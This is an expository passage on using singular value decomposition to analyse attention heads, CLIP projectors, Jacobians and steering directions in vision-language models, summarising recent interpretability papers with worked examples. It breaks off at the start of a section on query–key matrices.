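# Spectral analysis of attention and image–text alignment matrices in vision-language models

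## Vision-language models, their matrices and the singular value decomposition

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes both images and text. Some VLMs score how well a picture and a caption match, while others answer questions about a picture in words. Both kinds turn pixels and words into vectors (lists of numbers) that they can compare or combine, largely through matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. Spectral analysis splits a matrix into a ranked list of simple pieces, each consisting of an input direction, an output direction, and a number for how strongly the matrix connects them. Researchers then try to find out what the directions stand for, whether the model relies on them, and how changing them affects its answers.

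The singular value decomposition is much older than neural networks and can be explained in a page. Choosing which matrix to decompose is harder, because a VLM contains hundreds of candidates and computes more for every input. Choosing well requires some knowledge of how the models work.

### CLIP

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two separate networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector $f$, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector $g$. The two vectors can have different lengths, and there is no reason why coordinate 12 of one should be comparable to coordinate 12 of the other. CLIP therefore multiplies each vector by a matrix of its own, called a projector, and both products land in one shared space. The score is their cosine similarity, meaning the dot product after scaling each vector to length one. It is 1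 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With vectors written as rows, $W_i$ for the image projector and $W_t$ for the text projector,

$$\text{sim}(f,g)=\frac{(fW_i)(gW_t)^\top}{\lVert fW_i\rVert\,\lVert gW_t\rVert}$$

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both encoders and both projectors together on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes all N × N similarities. With their batch size of 32,768, that is just over a billion similarities, of which only 32,768 are for true pairs. For every image, a softmax (a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights summing to one) converts the N similarities into a probability for each caption, and the loss is high when the true caption gets a low probability. The same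 calculation is done for each caption over the N images, and the final loss is the average of the two. The training is called "contrastive" because it pulls true pairs together and pushes false ones apart. Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the words of each caption, but switched to matching because it was about four times as efficient as predicting even an unordered bag of those words.

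Some earlier contrastive systems put a small nonlinear network between the encoder and the shared space. Radford and colleagues noticed no difference in training efficiency without it and used plain matrices. This helps spectral analysis because the numerator above then contains one fixed product, $W_iW_t^\top$, which Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026) call the inter-modal operator in *IsoCLIP*.

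### Generative VLMs

A generative VLM generates text, and its standard design combines an image encoder, a connector and a language-model decoder. The decoder is an ordinary large language model, which works on tokens. A text token is a word or a fragment of one. The model looks up a vector for each token and predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. The connector turns the image encoder's output into vectors of the same width, so that the decoder can process them alongside the text. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL, a widely studied open model, puts these image vectors directly into the context, just as it does word vectors.

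LLaVA is one of the simplest models with this design. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it in *Visual Instruction Tuning* by joining CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna with a single trainable matrix. The first training stage used 595,000 image–caption pairs and updated only that matrix. The second used 158,000 instruction-following examples and updated both the matrix and the language model, but not the image encoder. A text-only GPT-4 had written these examples from captions and object positions.

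Many newer connectors are small multi-layer networks (MLPs). *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes LLaVA's connector as an MLP, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer MLP that merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one token. Because these connectors have a nonlinearity between their matrices, they don't have a single spectrum. An analyst can either study each layer's matrix separately or use the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, which describes the connector only near one particular input.

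An image usually becomes hundreds of tokens. The encoder cuts it into square patches, commonly 14 pixels on a side, so a 224 × 224 image gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches and a 336 × 336 image gives 24 × 24 = 576. A short question may take a dozen tokens, so in a matrix with one row per token, most rows belong to the image.

The three-part design is no longer universal. Most models still use a pretrained image encoder, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), but Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch along with the language model, and some models have no encoder and pass raw patches almost directly into the decoder. Brown and colleagues trained models of each design on common data with the same total compute. An encoder trained from scratch did as well as pretrained ones, but the encoder-free model did worse on questions about images, even after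 they enlarged its decoder to make up for the missing parameters. An encoder-free model has no separate vision layers for spectral analysis to decompose, because the matrices that process its images also process text.

Qwen3-VL also departs from the simple design by taking features from three intermediate levels of the image encoder and adding them inside the decoder's first three layers, in addition to supplying image tokens at the decoder's input. This scheme is based on an earlier model called DeepStack. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two routes matters by recolouring one object in a photograph for one route only, then asking the model for the object's colour. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, recolouring the object at the input changed 65–74% of the answers, while recolouring it in the features added inside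 the decoder changed none. In the original DeepStack model, the same tests changed 5% and 63% of the answers, respectively. An analysis of the image vectors at the decoder's input could therefore cover nearly everything that decides a colour answer in Qwen3-VL but miss most of it in DeepStack, although the two models have the same general layout.

### Tokens and the residual stream

The decoder of a generative VLM, CLIP's text encoder and CLIP's most studied image encoders are all transformers. In these image encoders, a linear map turns each patch into a vector of width D, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also puts an extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token starts the same for every image, and its final state becomes the image vector $f$. The end-of-text token has the same role in the text encoder.

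A transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Neither replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it, so the vector after L layers is a plain sum:

$$x^{L}=x^{0}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\text{attention}^{l}+\text{feed-forward}^{l}\right)$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes layers as "reading" from the stream when they multiply it by an input matrix and "writing" to it when they add a result back. Because the stream is a sum, an analyst can study the term that one component added separately from the rest.

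Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged basis. If we rotate every vector in it and rotate all the matrices that touch it to match, the model behaves exactly as before, so it makes little sense to ask what coordinate 300 of the stream means. A useful method has to find directions without relying on these coordinates. A singular value decomposition of the weights does this, because such a rotation leaves the singular values unchanged and turns the singular vectors along with everything else.

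Layer normalisation spoils the picture slightly. Before each block reads from the stream, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, handle this for CLIP by "folding". They multiply the gains into the weight matrix that follows, and remove from the weights the one direction that mean subtraction deletes anyway. Only the division is left over, and it changes a vector's length, not its direction. Folding changes the numbers, though. The singular values of a folded matrix and an unfolded one differ, and comparing spectra across two papers requires knowing which each paper used. (Many recent decoders, including the Qwen3-style ones that Brown and colleagues trained, use a variant without mean subtraction, where only the gains need folding.)

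### One attention head

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel and add their outputs. Put the token vectors into a matrix $X$, one row per token. A head has four weight matrices. Two of them, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, shrink each token's vector to a short query and a short key of $d_h$ numbers each. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score, and a softmax over each row of scores gives the attention map: a table of how much weight each token puts on each other token. A third matrix, $W_V$, shrinks each token to a short value. The head averages the values with the attention weights, and the fourth matrix, $W_O$, expands the result back to width D. In one line, leaving out bias terms,

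$$\text{head}(X)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X\,W_QW_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)X\,W_VW_O$$

The four matrices occur only in two products. The query–key matrix $W_{QK}=W_QW_K^\top$ determines how strongly one token attends to another, and therefore which tokens information comes from. The value–output matrix $W_{VO}=W_VW_O$ determines what the head takes from an attended token and adds to the attending one. In an example from Gentile and colleagues, the query–key matrix can make the class token attend to the apple patch in a picture of an apple, and the value–output matrix then determines that "redness" is copied.

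Elhage and colleagues explain why the attention map and the value–output matrix $W_{VO}$ can be studied separately. The attention map multiplies $X$ from the left and mixes tokens, while $W_{VO}$ multiplies it from the right and treats every token identically. If we record all the attention maps from one run of the model and hold them fixed, each head is a linear function of its (normalised) input, and $W_{VO}$ completely describes what the head does to a token's content. The separation has limits across layers, since one head's output can change where a later head attends.

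Working with the products also removes an ambiguity. Multiplying $W_V$ on the right by any invertible matrix and $W_O$ on the left by its inverse leaves the head's output and the product $W_{VO}$ unchanged, but it can change the spectrum of $W_V$. The spectrum of $W_V$ alone therefore depends partly on which of these equivalent pairs training happened to produce.

Both products are D × D, but their rank (the number of independent directions) is at most $d_h$, because everything passes through a bottleneck of $d_h$ numbers. Typical values of $d_h$ are 64 and 128. The CLIP image encoder that Gentile and colleagues study, ViT-L/14, has 24 layers of 16 heads, with $d_h=64$ and D = 1,024. Each of its 768 head matrices, two per head, has over a million entries but at most 64 non-zero singular values. The decomposition can be computed from the two thin factors and a 64 × 64 problem between them,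 without forming the large matrix.

The query–key matrix needs more careful treatment in newer decoders. The backbones that Brown and colleagues trained use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so there is effectively a different query–key matrix for every distance between two tokens. They also use query–key normalisation, which rescales each query and key before the dot product, so a fixed matrix gives each score only up to a factor that varies from token to token. Neither method affects the value–output matrix. In addition, these models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so the query–key and value–output matrices of those heads are not independent.

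### The singular value decomposition

Every matrix M, square or not, has a singular value decomposition (SVD). In the row-vector convention, where M acts on an input x as the product xM, it reads

$$M=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i^\top v_i\qquad\text{so that}\qquad xM=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(x\cdot u_i)\,v_i$$

The $u_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $v_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are never negative and are listed in descending order; the whole list is called the spectrum. In the second formula, for each $i$, the matrix takes the component of $x$ along the read direction $u_i$, multiplies it by the gain $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along the write direction $v_i$. Textbooks call $u_i$ the left singular vector and $v_i$ the right singular vector.

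Authors who write vectors as columns swap the left and right sides. Elhage and colleagues use this convention, so their value–output matrix is $W_OW_V$, and Magistri and colleagues write the projector product as $W_i^\top W_t$. The content is the same, but a right singular vector of a head's weights in one paper can be a left singular vector in another.

A small example shows all the parts. Take

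$$M=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\0&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values of M are √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24. The first pair has read direction (1, 1)/√2 and write direction (1, 3)/√10; the second has read direction (1, −1)/√2 and write direction (3, −1)/√10. Multiplying (1, 1) by M confirms the first pair, since the result, (3, 9), points along (1, 3) and is about 6.71 times as long as (1, 1). A general input has a component along each read direction. For example, (1, 0) splits into (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which are equal in length. M maps the first component to (1.5, 4.5) and the second to (1.5, −0.5), and these add up to (3, 4), the top row of M.

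The squared size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, here 9 + 16 + 0 + 25 = 50. It always equals the sum of the squared singular values, here 45 + 5, so the first pair accounts for 90% of the total.

The decomposition does not determine the singular vectors uniquely. Flipping the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ together leaves M unchanged, so the sign of either vector alone has no meaning. If two singular values are equal, their left singular vectors can also be rotated within the plane they span, provided the right singular vectors are rotated in the same way. Where a spectrum is nearly flat, a tiny change in the weights can rotate individual singular vectors a long way, so they are less reliable.

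### Low-rank approximation, effective rank and principal components

Analysts rarely look at every pair, and the Eckart–Young theorem justifies keeping only the first few. If $M_k$ is the sum of the k pairs with the largest singular values, no other matrix of rank k is closer to M. *The Eckart–Young–Mirsky Theorem* (Shiozaki, 2026) states this for two measures of distance, the square root of the summed squared errors (the Frobenius norm) and the largest error that any unit-length input can produce (the operator norm). In the example, the first pair alone gives a matrix with both rows equal to (1.5, 4.5), and the squared error is 5. Setting the first column of M to zero also gives a matrix of rank one, but with a squared error of 9.

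This theorem concerns the distance between matrices, regardless of which inputs occur. For the input (1, −1), the first pair in the example contributes nothing despite its 90% share, and the whole output comes from the pair that a rank-one approximation discards. Similarly, Gentile and colleagues note that how much an attention head's write direction adds to the stream depends on the singular value, on how well actual tokens line up with the read direction, and on the attention weights.

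For a single number that describes how concentrated a spectrum is, many papers use the effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in *The Effective Rank* (2007) as a version of rank that can take non-integer values. Ordinary rank counts every non-zero singular value equally, however small. Effective rank divides each singular value by their total to get shares $p_i$, then takes the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

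$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank is n when there are n equal singular values, and it approaches 1 when one value dominates. In the example, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.562 and the effective rank is about 1.75. Squaring the singular values first would change the shares to 0.9 and 0.1 and the effective rank to 1.38, so figures from the two versions are not comparable.

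The SVD can be applied to a matrix of data as well as a matrix of weights. *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (Xi, Tian et al., 2026) applies it to hidden states, the matrix of residual-stream vectors for one input, with a row for each token. The right singular vectors are directions in the stream along which the tokens spread out, and the left singular vectors give each token's share in each direction. Neither set represents directions that are "read" or "written" in this case.

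If the analyst first subtracts the average row from every row, the singular value decomposition gives principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The right singular vectors are the principal components, and the squared singular values, divided by the number of rows minus one, are the variances along them. In *Lecture 7* of a recorded MIT course, Strang therefore presents Eckart–Young as the theorem behind PCA. Without the subtraction, the first right singular vector often points roughly along the average row, which reveals little about how the rows differ.

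### Which matrix answers which question

The matrices that researchers decompose differ most in what is needed to compute them. Gentile and colleagues need only CLIP's weights to list what an attention head can write, and Magistri and colleagues need only its two projectors. These results hold for every input, but they don't show which directions a given image uses. Hidden states and attention maps do, but only for the inputs that researchers run through the model. A cross-covariance matrix requires more data. To compute it, researchers take the embeddings of many images and their captions, subtract each set's average, and measure how strongly every image coordinate varies with every caption coordinate.

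| Matrix | What it takes to compute | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Head weights (query–key or value–output) | Weights only | Which tokens can attend to which, and what can the head copy? |
| Product of CLIP's projectors | Weights only | Which image directions does the similarity score match with which text directions? |
| Cross-covariance of paired embeddings | Many images with captions | Which image directions vary together with which caption directions? |
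| Attention map | One input | How many distinct patterns of attention are there between these tokens? |
| Hidden states | One input or a batch | Over how many directions do the token vectors spread, and which ones? |
| Differences of hidden states | Matched pairs of inputs or answers | Which directions separate two conditions, such as a correct and a false description? |
| Jacobian | One input and the model's derivatives | Which small change would alter the output most? |

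## Finding the directions that most change a model's answer

The singular values of a weight matrix rank its directions by gain, but the pair of singular vectors with the largest gain can contribute nothing, as it did for the earlier input (1, −1). Even a large addition to the residual stream may not change the answer if it points in a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

To see how these parts combine, take an attention head with value–output matrix $W_{VO}$ and singular pairs $u_i$, $\sigma_i$, $v_i$. Suppose the head puts attention weight $a$ on a token with vector $x$. It then adds $a\,xW_{VO}$ to the attending token's vector. Next, choose a number to stand for the answer. A common choice is the difference between two logits, such as the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue", where a logit is a candidate token's score before the final softmax. Let $g$ be the gradient of that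 number, the vector of its derivatives with respect to each coordinate of the attending token's vector. To first order, pair $i$ changes the number by

$$\text{effect}_i\approx a\,(x\cdot u_i)\;\sigma_i\;(v_i\cdot g)$$

Besides the attention weight, the three factors are the input's component along the read direction, the singular value, and the write direction's component along the gradient. For any one token, the attention weight scales all of a head's pairs equally, so it affects comparisons between heads or tokens but not the ranking of pairs within a head.

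The 2 × 2 matrix in the previous section has gains of 6.7 and 2.2. Suppose the inputs vary by 0.1 along the first read direction and by 1.0 along the second, and set the attention weight and both gradient factors to 1. The effects are then 0.67 and 2.2, so the second pair has more than three times the effect of the first, despite having a third of the gain. The effects also depend on the gradient. If the answer depends only on the first output coordinate, the gradient factors are 0.32 and 0.95, and the effects are 0.21 and 2.1. If the answer depends only on the second output coordinate, the effects are 0.64 and −0.71, which nearly cancel for an input that is high along both read directions.

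This is a first-order estimate. It holds the attention weights fixed and assumes that the gradient stays the same as the vector moves, which is reasonable for small changes and can fail badly for large ones. (Attention scores also depend on more than gain, and in some heads the directions with small singular values dominate them.)

A plain SVD of the weights measures only how much they amplify each direction, so it requires no data. An SVD weighted by activations also accounts for the size of typical inputs, so it requires a sample of them. The SVD of a Jacobian measures the effect on the output through every layer in between, but only near one input.

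### Weighting the decomposition by activations

Truncating a plain SVD gives the low-rank matrix $W'$ closest to $W$. An activation-weighted SVD gives the one whose *outputs* are closest on a sample of real inputs. If the rows of $X$ are those inputs, the error to minimise changes from $\lVert W-W'\rVert$ to $\lVert XW-XW'\rVert$, and

$$\lVert XW-XW'\rVert_F^2=\lVert C^{1/2}(W-W')\rVert_F^2,\qquad C=X^\top X$$

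The solution is to take the SVD of $C^{1/2}W$, keep the first few pairs, and multiply by $C^{-1/2}$ to undo the weighting. In the example, the weighting multiplies the gains by 0.1 and 1.0, giving new singular values of 0.67 and 2.2, so the two pairs swap places. Real inputs rarely vary exactly along a matrix's read directions, so the weighting usually changes the directions as well as their order. $C$ is not centred here, so a constant offset in the activations counts as much as real variation.

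*MHA2MLA-VLM* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this to VLMs to save memory. While a model generates an answer, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory when hundreds of them are image tokens. The method replaces the key and value weights with low-rank factors, so the model can store a shorter vector for each token.

Image and text activations differ in scale, so the larger ones can dominate when both go into one matrix $C$. Suppose a weight matrix has a gain of 1 along a direction where image tokens have size 10, and a gain of 5 along a direction where text tokens have size 1. The weighted singular values are 10 and 5. A rank-one approximation keeps the image direction and loses all of the text tokens' output, even though the matrix amplifies their direction five times as much. Because $C$ is a sum over tokens, having many image tokens can have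 the same effect as having large image activations.

Fan and colleagues address this with a modality-decoupled SVD. They compute one $C$ from image tokens and another from text tokens, then decompose the same weight matrix twice, so each type of token gets its own low-rank factors. They prove that the smallest possible joint error is at least as large as the sum of the two smallest separate errors. This follows directly because the error of any shared approximation splits into an image part and a text part, and neither can be below its own minimum. In Qwen2.5-VL, the reduction in error from using separate factors grows with depth and reaches 35.85% of the squared error in the last layer.

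The benefit for answers is much smaller. In LLaVA-NeXT, a successor of LLaVA, decoupling raised the average benchmark score from 69.25 to 69.70 at one level of compression and from 67.14 to 67.56 at a stronger one. These scores come after fine-tuning, which can make up for a poor starting matrix. A more basic reason not to expect a close match is that a weighted SVD does not use the answer's gradient, so it preserves whatever is large in the keys and values, whether or not the answer depends on it.

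### The Jacobian at one input

A Jacobian $J$ supplies the missing factor, since a small change $\delta$ to an internal vector changes the output by about $\delta J$. The top read direction of $J$ is the unit-length change that moves the output furthest. (The papers below write vectors as columns, so their $J$ is the transpose of the one used here.)

The gradient of the logit difference between two answers, such as "red" and "blue", is the input direction that changes that difference fastest, so no decomposition is needed. An SVD of the Jacobian is useful when the output is a vector, such as the last hidden state. The model multiplies that state by an unembedding matrix, which has one vector per vocabulary token, to get the logits. But the input change that moves the hidden state furthest may not be the one that replaces "red" with "blue". The Jacobian also contains no information about which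 inputs occur, so its top input direction may be one along which real inputs hardly vary.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) decomposes a modified Jacobian, called the detached Jacobian. The Swish function, a common nonlinearity in language models, illustrates the difference. It multiplies a number $x$ by a gate $s(x)$ between 0 and 1. At $x=2$, the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary derivative is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.76. If we treat the gate as a constant, the derivative is 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives the output exactly.

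Golden does the same throughout a language model, treating the divisor in each normalisation, the nonlinear factor in each activation function and all the attention weights as constants during differentiation. This extends the approach of Elhage and colleagues, who held attention maps fixed. The result is one square matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the products reproduces the model's output vector, with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. Golden reports such reconstructions for several model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

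The singular values of these matrices fall extremely fast. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Golden converts the leading singular vectors to their nearest tokens. The write directions give candidate answers such as "most" and "one", and the read directions give words from the prompt such as "bridge" and "Marin", along with words that have no clear relation to it. Golden also measures stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value (50/45, or about 1.1, for the 2 × 2 example). Stable rank falls with depth for the mapping from the input to each layer of the same model. Vectors from early layers don't decode to anything readable.

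The words are suggestive, but finding the predicted word among them is weaker evidence than it may seem. The matrices reproduce the predicted vector, so that vector has to be a combination of the write directions.

A larger problem is that the detached Jacobian doesn't reliably predict how the output changes when the input does. In the Swish example, raising $x$ from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by 0.109. The ordinary derivative predicts this correctly, while the detached one predicts 0.088. The detached Jacobian accounts for the output at one input, and Golden notes that it can be extremely different a short distance away. Golden did use it in a pilot test of steering, which means changing internal vectors to alter what a model writes. Golden computed the matrix for "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the processing of other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of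 the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The test used the whole matrix, so it didn't show that any one singular direction was responsible.

### Averaging Jacobians over contexts

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a different tool in 2026, the Jacobian lens. It uses ordinary derivatives and averages them over many texts. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, write it as

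$$J=\mathbb{E}_{\text{contexts}}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{\tau=1}^{H}\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t+\tau)}{\partial h_{\text{layer}}(t)}\right]$$

Here $h_{\text{layer}}(t)$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at the chosen layer, and $h_{\text{final}}(t+\tau)$ is the last layer's state $\tau$ tokens later. Multiplying a hidden state by $J$, normalising the result and applying the unembedding matrix gives a list of words that the state tends to promote. Each word $q$ also has a direction at the chosen layer, $j_q=w_qJ^\top$, where $w_q$ is the word's unembedding vector.

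None of this requires an SVD. Gurnee and colleagues describe a hidden state as a sum of a few word directions with non-negative weights. Ostrow and colleagues add the SVD afterwards, to explain what the average contains. With $u_i$ and $v_i$ as the read and write directions of $J$,

$$j_q=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot w_q)\,u_i$$

The dot product of $j_q$ with a hidden state $x$ is then a sum of terms $(x\cdot u_i)\,\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot w_q)$. Each term has the same three factors as at the start of this section, with the word's unembedding vector in place of the gradient.

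The average of several matrices can have a very different spectrum from the matrices themselves. For example, the diagonal matrices diag(10, 1) and diag(1, 10) each have one dominant direction, but their average, diag(5.5, 5.5), has none. Ostrow and colleagues prove a general version in which every matrix has the same steeply falling spectrum but the average has a flat one. Averaging can also remove a direction that raises an output in half the contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, because the two effects cancel.

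They checked this on four language models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, using 96 texts that included news, code, poems and recipes. They compared the 100 largest singular values of each Jacobian with those of the average Jacobian, and did the same for the singular vectors. The average differed visibly from the individual Jacobians in both, so its spectrum is a poor guide to how many directions matter in any one text.

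What survives the averaging follows from a formula for the largest singular value:

$$\sigma_1=\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\;a(u)\,\rho_\tau(u)\,\rho_c(u)$$

The magnitude $a(u)$ is the average size of the response to a small push along $u$. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is the share of that response left after averaging over later token positions, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ is the share left after averaging over texts. Both lie between 0 and 1. A direction ranks high if its effect is large and stays much the same from token to token and from text to text. A document's topic would be a good candidate, whereas a word's grammatical role changes too quickly.

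On held-out text, the top 50 read directions of the average scored higher than random directions on all three quantities. Principal components were less consistent, though they sometimes matched the lens on magnitude, most clearly in Qwen3-14B. Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction the lens selects can account for almost none or almost all of the variance in the hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues had found that their word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Such a low share need not count against the lens, since variance and influence on the output are separate properties.

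The drawback is that this approach misses directions whose effect depends on context. This matters for questions about images, because the same change to an image vector may alter the answer to one question but have no effect on the answer to another.

### Decoder-as-a-Probe

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, keep the question fixed and average over images instead. Their method estimates a single linear map from a VLM's image tokens to the hidden state that produces the answer. It requires no SVD. They tested it mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B with questions such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?"

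Once the question is fixed, the decoder is a function $f$ of the image vectors $v_1,\dots,v_N$. For a slightly different image with vectors $v'_i$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$f(V')\approx f(V)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v'_i-v_i)\,J_i$$

Each image token has its own large matrix $J_i$, and all of these matrices change with the image. Two simplifying assumptions reduce them to a single matrix $J$ per image. First, tokens outside the object don't affect the answer, so their matrices are zero. Second, the $m$ tokens on the object contribute equally to the same map, so $J_i=J/m$ for each of them. The expansion then depends only on the average of the object's vectors, $\hat v$, and becomes $f(V)+(\hat v'-\hat v)J$.

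The remaining step is to average $J$ over images, because a Jacobian from a single image is noisy. The decoder is nonlinear, so its derivatives differ from one image to the next. The last layer makes this worse because training pushes the final hidden states for inputs with the same next token very close together, an effect known as neural collapse. As an object's colour shifts gradually from yellow to orange, the final state barely moves, then changes quickly, then barely moves again, so the derivative is huge near the boundary between the two colours and tiny elsewhere. For questions with open-ended answers, de Senneville and colleagues therefore stop one layer earlier. This raised accuracy from 40.5% to 53.3% on colours, materials, shapes and activities that were absent from the images used for the estimate.

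They also drop the constant term of the expansion because it favours common words and the answers in the estimation images. For example, it made "gray" about 49 times as likely as "silver". But without it, the map returns words that don't answer the question, such as "taxi" when the answer should be a colour. So they use the constant term only to shortlist plausible words, 200 for an attribute and 5,000 for an object's name.

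To change an answer from a source word to a target word, they compute $\delta=(w_{\text{target}}-w_{\text{source}})J^\top$, scale it to the typical length of the image vectors, and add it to every token on the object. If the linear approximation held exactly, no other change of that length would raise the target's logit further relative to the source's. This is the single-answer case from earlier, where the gradient gives the direction, so no decomposition is needed.

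The table gives the percentage of objects for which the model then answered with the target word. The comparison methods are a linear classifier trained on labelled objects and the difference between class averages. "New targets" are words not illustrated by any image used in the estimate.

| Method | Images per concept | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
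| Class averages | 256 | 39.8 | 42.3 | 35.0 | 31.7 | 28.0 |
| Trained classifier | 256 | 57.0 | 50.7 | 42.8 | 44.2 | 5.0 |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 1 | 75.2 | 76.5 | 82.0 | 57.2 | 27.5 |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 16 | 83.5 | 82.2 | 86.3 | 80.3 | 43.8 |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe, new targets | 16 | 25.2 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 35.1 | 20.7 |

Each estimate covers four concepts, so even the row with one image per concept averages four Jacobians. Going from 4 images to 64 improves results a little for colours and a lot for activities. On four other VLMs, the 16-image version beat both comparison methods in every category except object names on InternVL3.5-8B, where it scored 17.2% and class averages scored 18.0%.

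A successful edit could still damage the model's perception of other things. To test this, de Senneville and colleagues set each method to a strength at which it succeeded 40% of the time, then asked the model unrelated questions. When the edits targeted yes-or-no attributes, they changed the model's name for the object in 4.7% of cases, compared with 16.8% for the trained classifier and 19.7% for class averages. For colours, materials, shapes and activities, the difference was smaller, at 8.7% compared with 10.9% for the classifier. The edits also worked when the question was in Chinese, except for object names, where success fell from 43.8% to 11.7%.

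Singular values are used only in a side measurement, the participation ratio $(\sum\sigma_i^2)^2/\sum\sigma_i^4$, which is another way to count the directions that contribute substantially. It was 79 for the colour map, 107 for material, 12 for shape, 100 for activity and 98 for object names, in a space of 2,560 dimensions. These maps are far from the extremely low rank that Golden found, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Golden's matrices are detached and computed for a single prompt, and averaging over images can by itself spread out a spectrum. The high counts are consistent with the finding that the colour map also passes information about other attributes, which is why the shortlist is necessary.

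The linear map is better at steering the model's answers than at reproducing them. With the shortlist, its top word matched the model's next token only about a third of the time. Some failures come from the simplifications. The model recognises "laughing" with 95% accuracy but the map reaches only 66%, probably because a face covers few of a person's tokens and averaging dilutes it. Other failures come from ambiguous wording or from how words are split into tokens. The model treated "What state is this in?" as a question about geography, so the map for that question gave "Hawaii" for some objects. Steering towards "maroon" never worked, because the word has no token of its own and the method targets only its first fragment, "mar".

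### Carrying directions from language models to vision models

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether word directions are similar enough across models to be reused. If not, researchers would have to compute them afresh for each model. The hypothesis in the title is that models trained on different kinds of data converge on a similar representation of the world. Earlier tests compared hidden states, whereas Murphy and Brostow compared Jacobian-lens directions, which describe how changes to hidden states affect outputs.

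The first comparison used angles, because coordinates in different models have no common meaning. It computed the cosine similarity between every pair of word directions for 1,456 words in each of 23 language models, then measured how well the resulting tables agreed across model families. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, late layers scored 0.78, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. Much of the agreement is already present in the unembedding vectors, which scored 0.64 without any Jacobian.

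They then fitted a rotation from one model's word directions to another's, the only step that needed an SVD. They multiplied the two matrices of word directions together, took the SVD of the product, and replaced all the singular values with 1. The resulting map preserves angles and lengths within the directions it matches. Between language models, the rotation reproduced 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map, on words that weren't used to fit either map.

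The same approach works from text to images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-2B. They then added it to the patches in one half of a picture with a dog on each side. Across 24 word pairs and four source models, Qwen3-VL named the new object only in the edited half in 92% of tests. Directions computed from Qwen3-VL itself succeeded every time. Not all of this is a change in perception, since the same edits also produced the new object's name on 26% of plain grey images. When the whole image was edited, rotating the language models' lens directions worked in 84% of tests, and rotating their plain unembedding vectors worked in 78%.

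Qwen3-VL learned from paired images and text, which could explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers trained without text, on pictures labeled only with one of 1,000 class numbers. Rotated directions from language models raised the score of the right class in all 437 pairings, but the effect was 23% of what the classifier's own direction achieved. The best linear map reached only 27%, so restricting the map to a rotation explains little of the shortfall. About two-thirds of the increase also went to related classes, such as other breeds of dog. The agreement between CLIP's image encoder and language models disappeared once Murphy and Brostow removed the part that CLIP's own text encoder could explain.

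## Decomposing query–key matrices: what attends to what

The three-factor formula in the previous section took the attention weight $a$ as given. A head computes that weight using its query–key matrix $W_{QK}=W_QW_K^\top$. The SVD of this matrix splits each attention score into a sum of terms, each matching a direction in the attending token with a direction in the attended one. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to image models, including CLIP's image encoder. There seems to be no published equivalent for the decoder of a generative VLM, and several features of those decoders make the method harder to apply.

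### One score as a sum of matches

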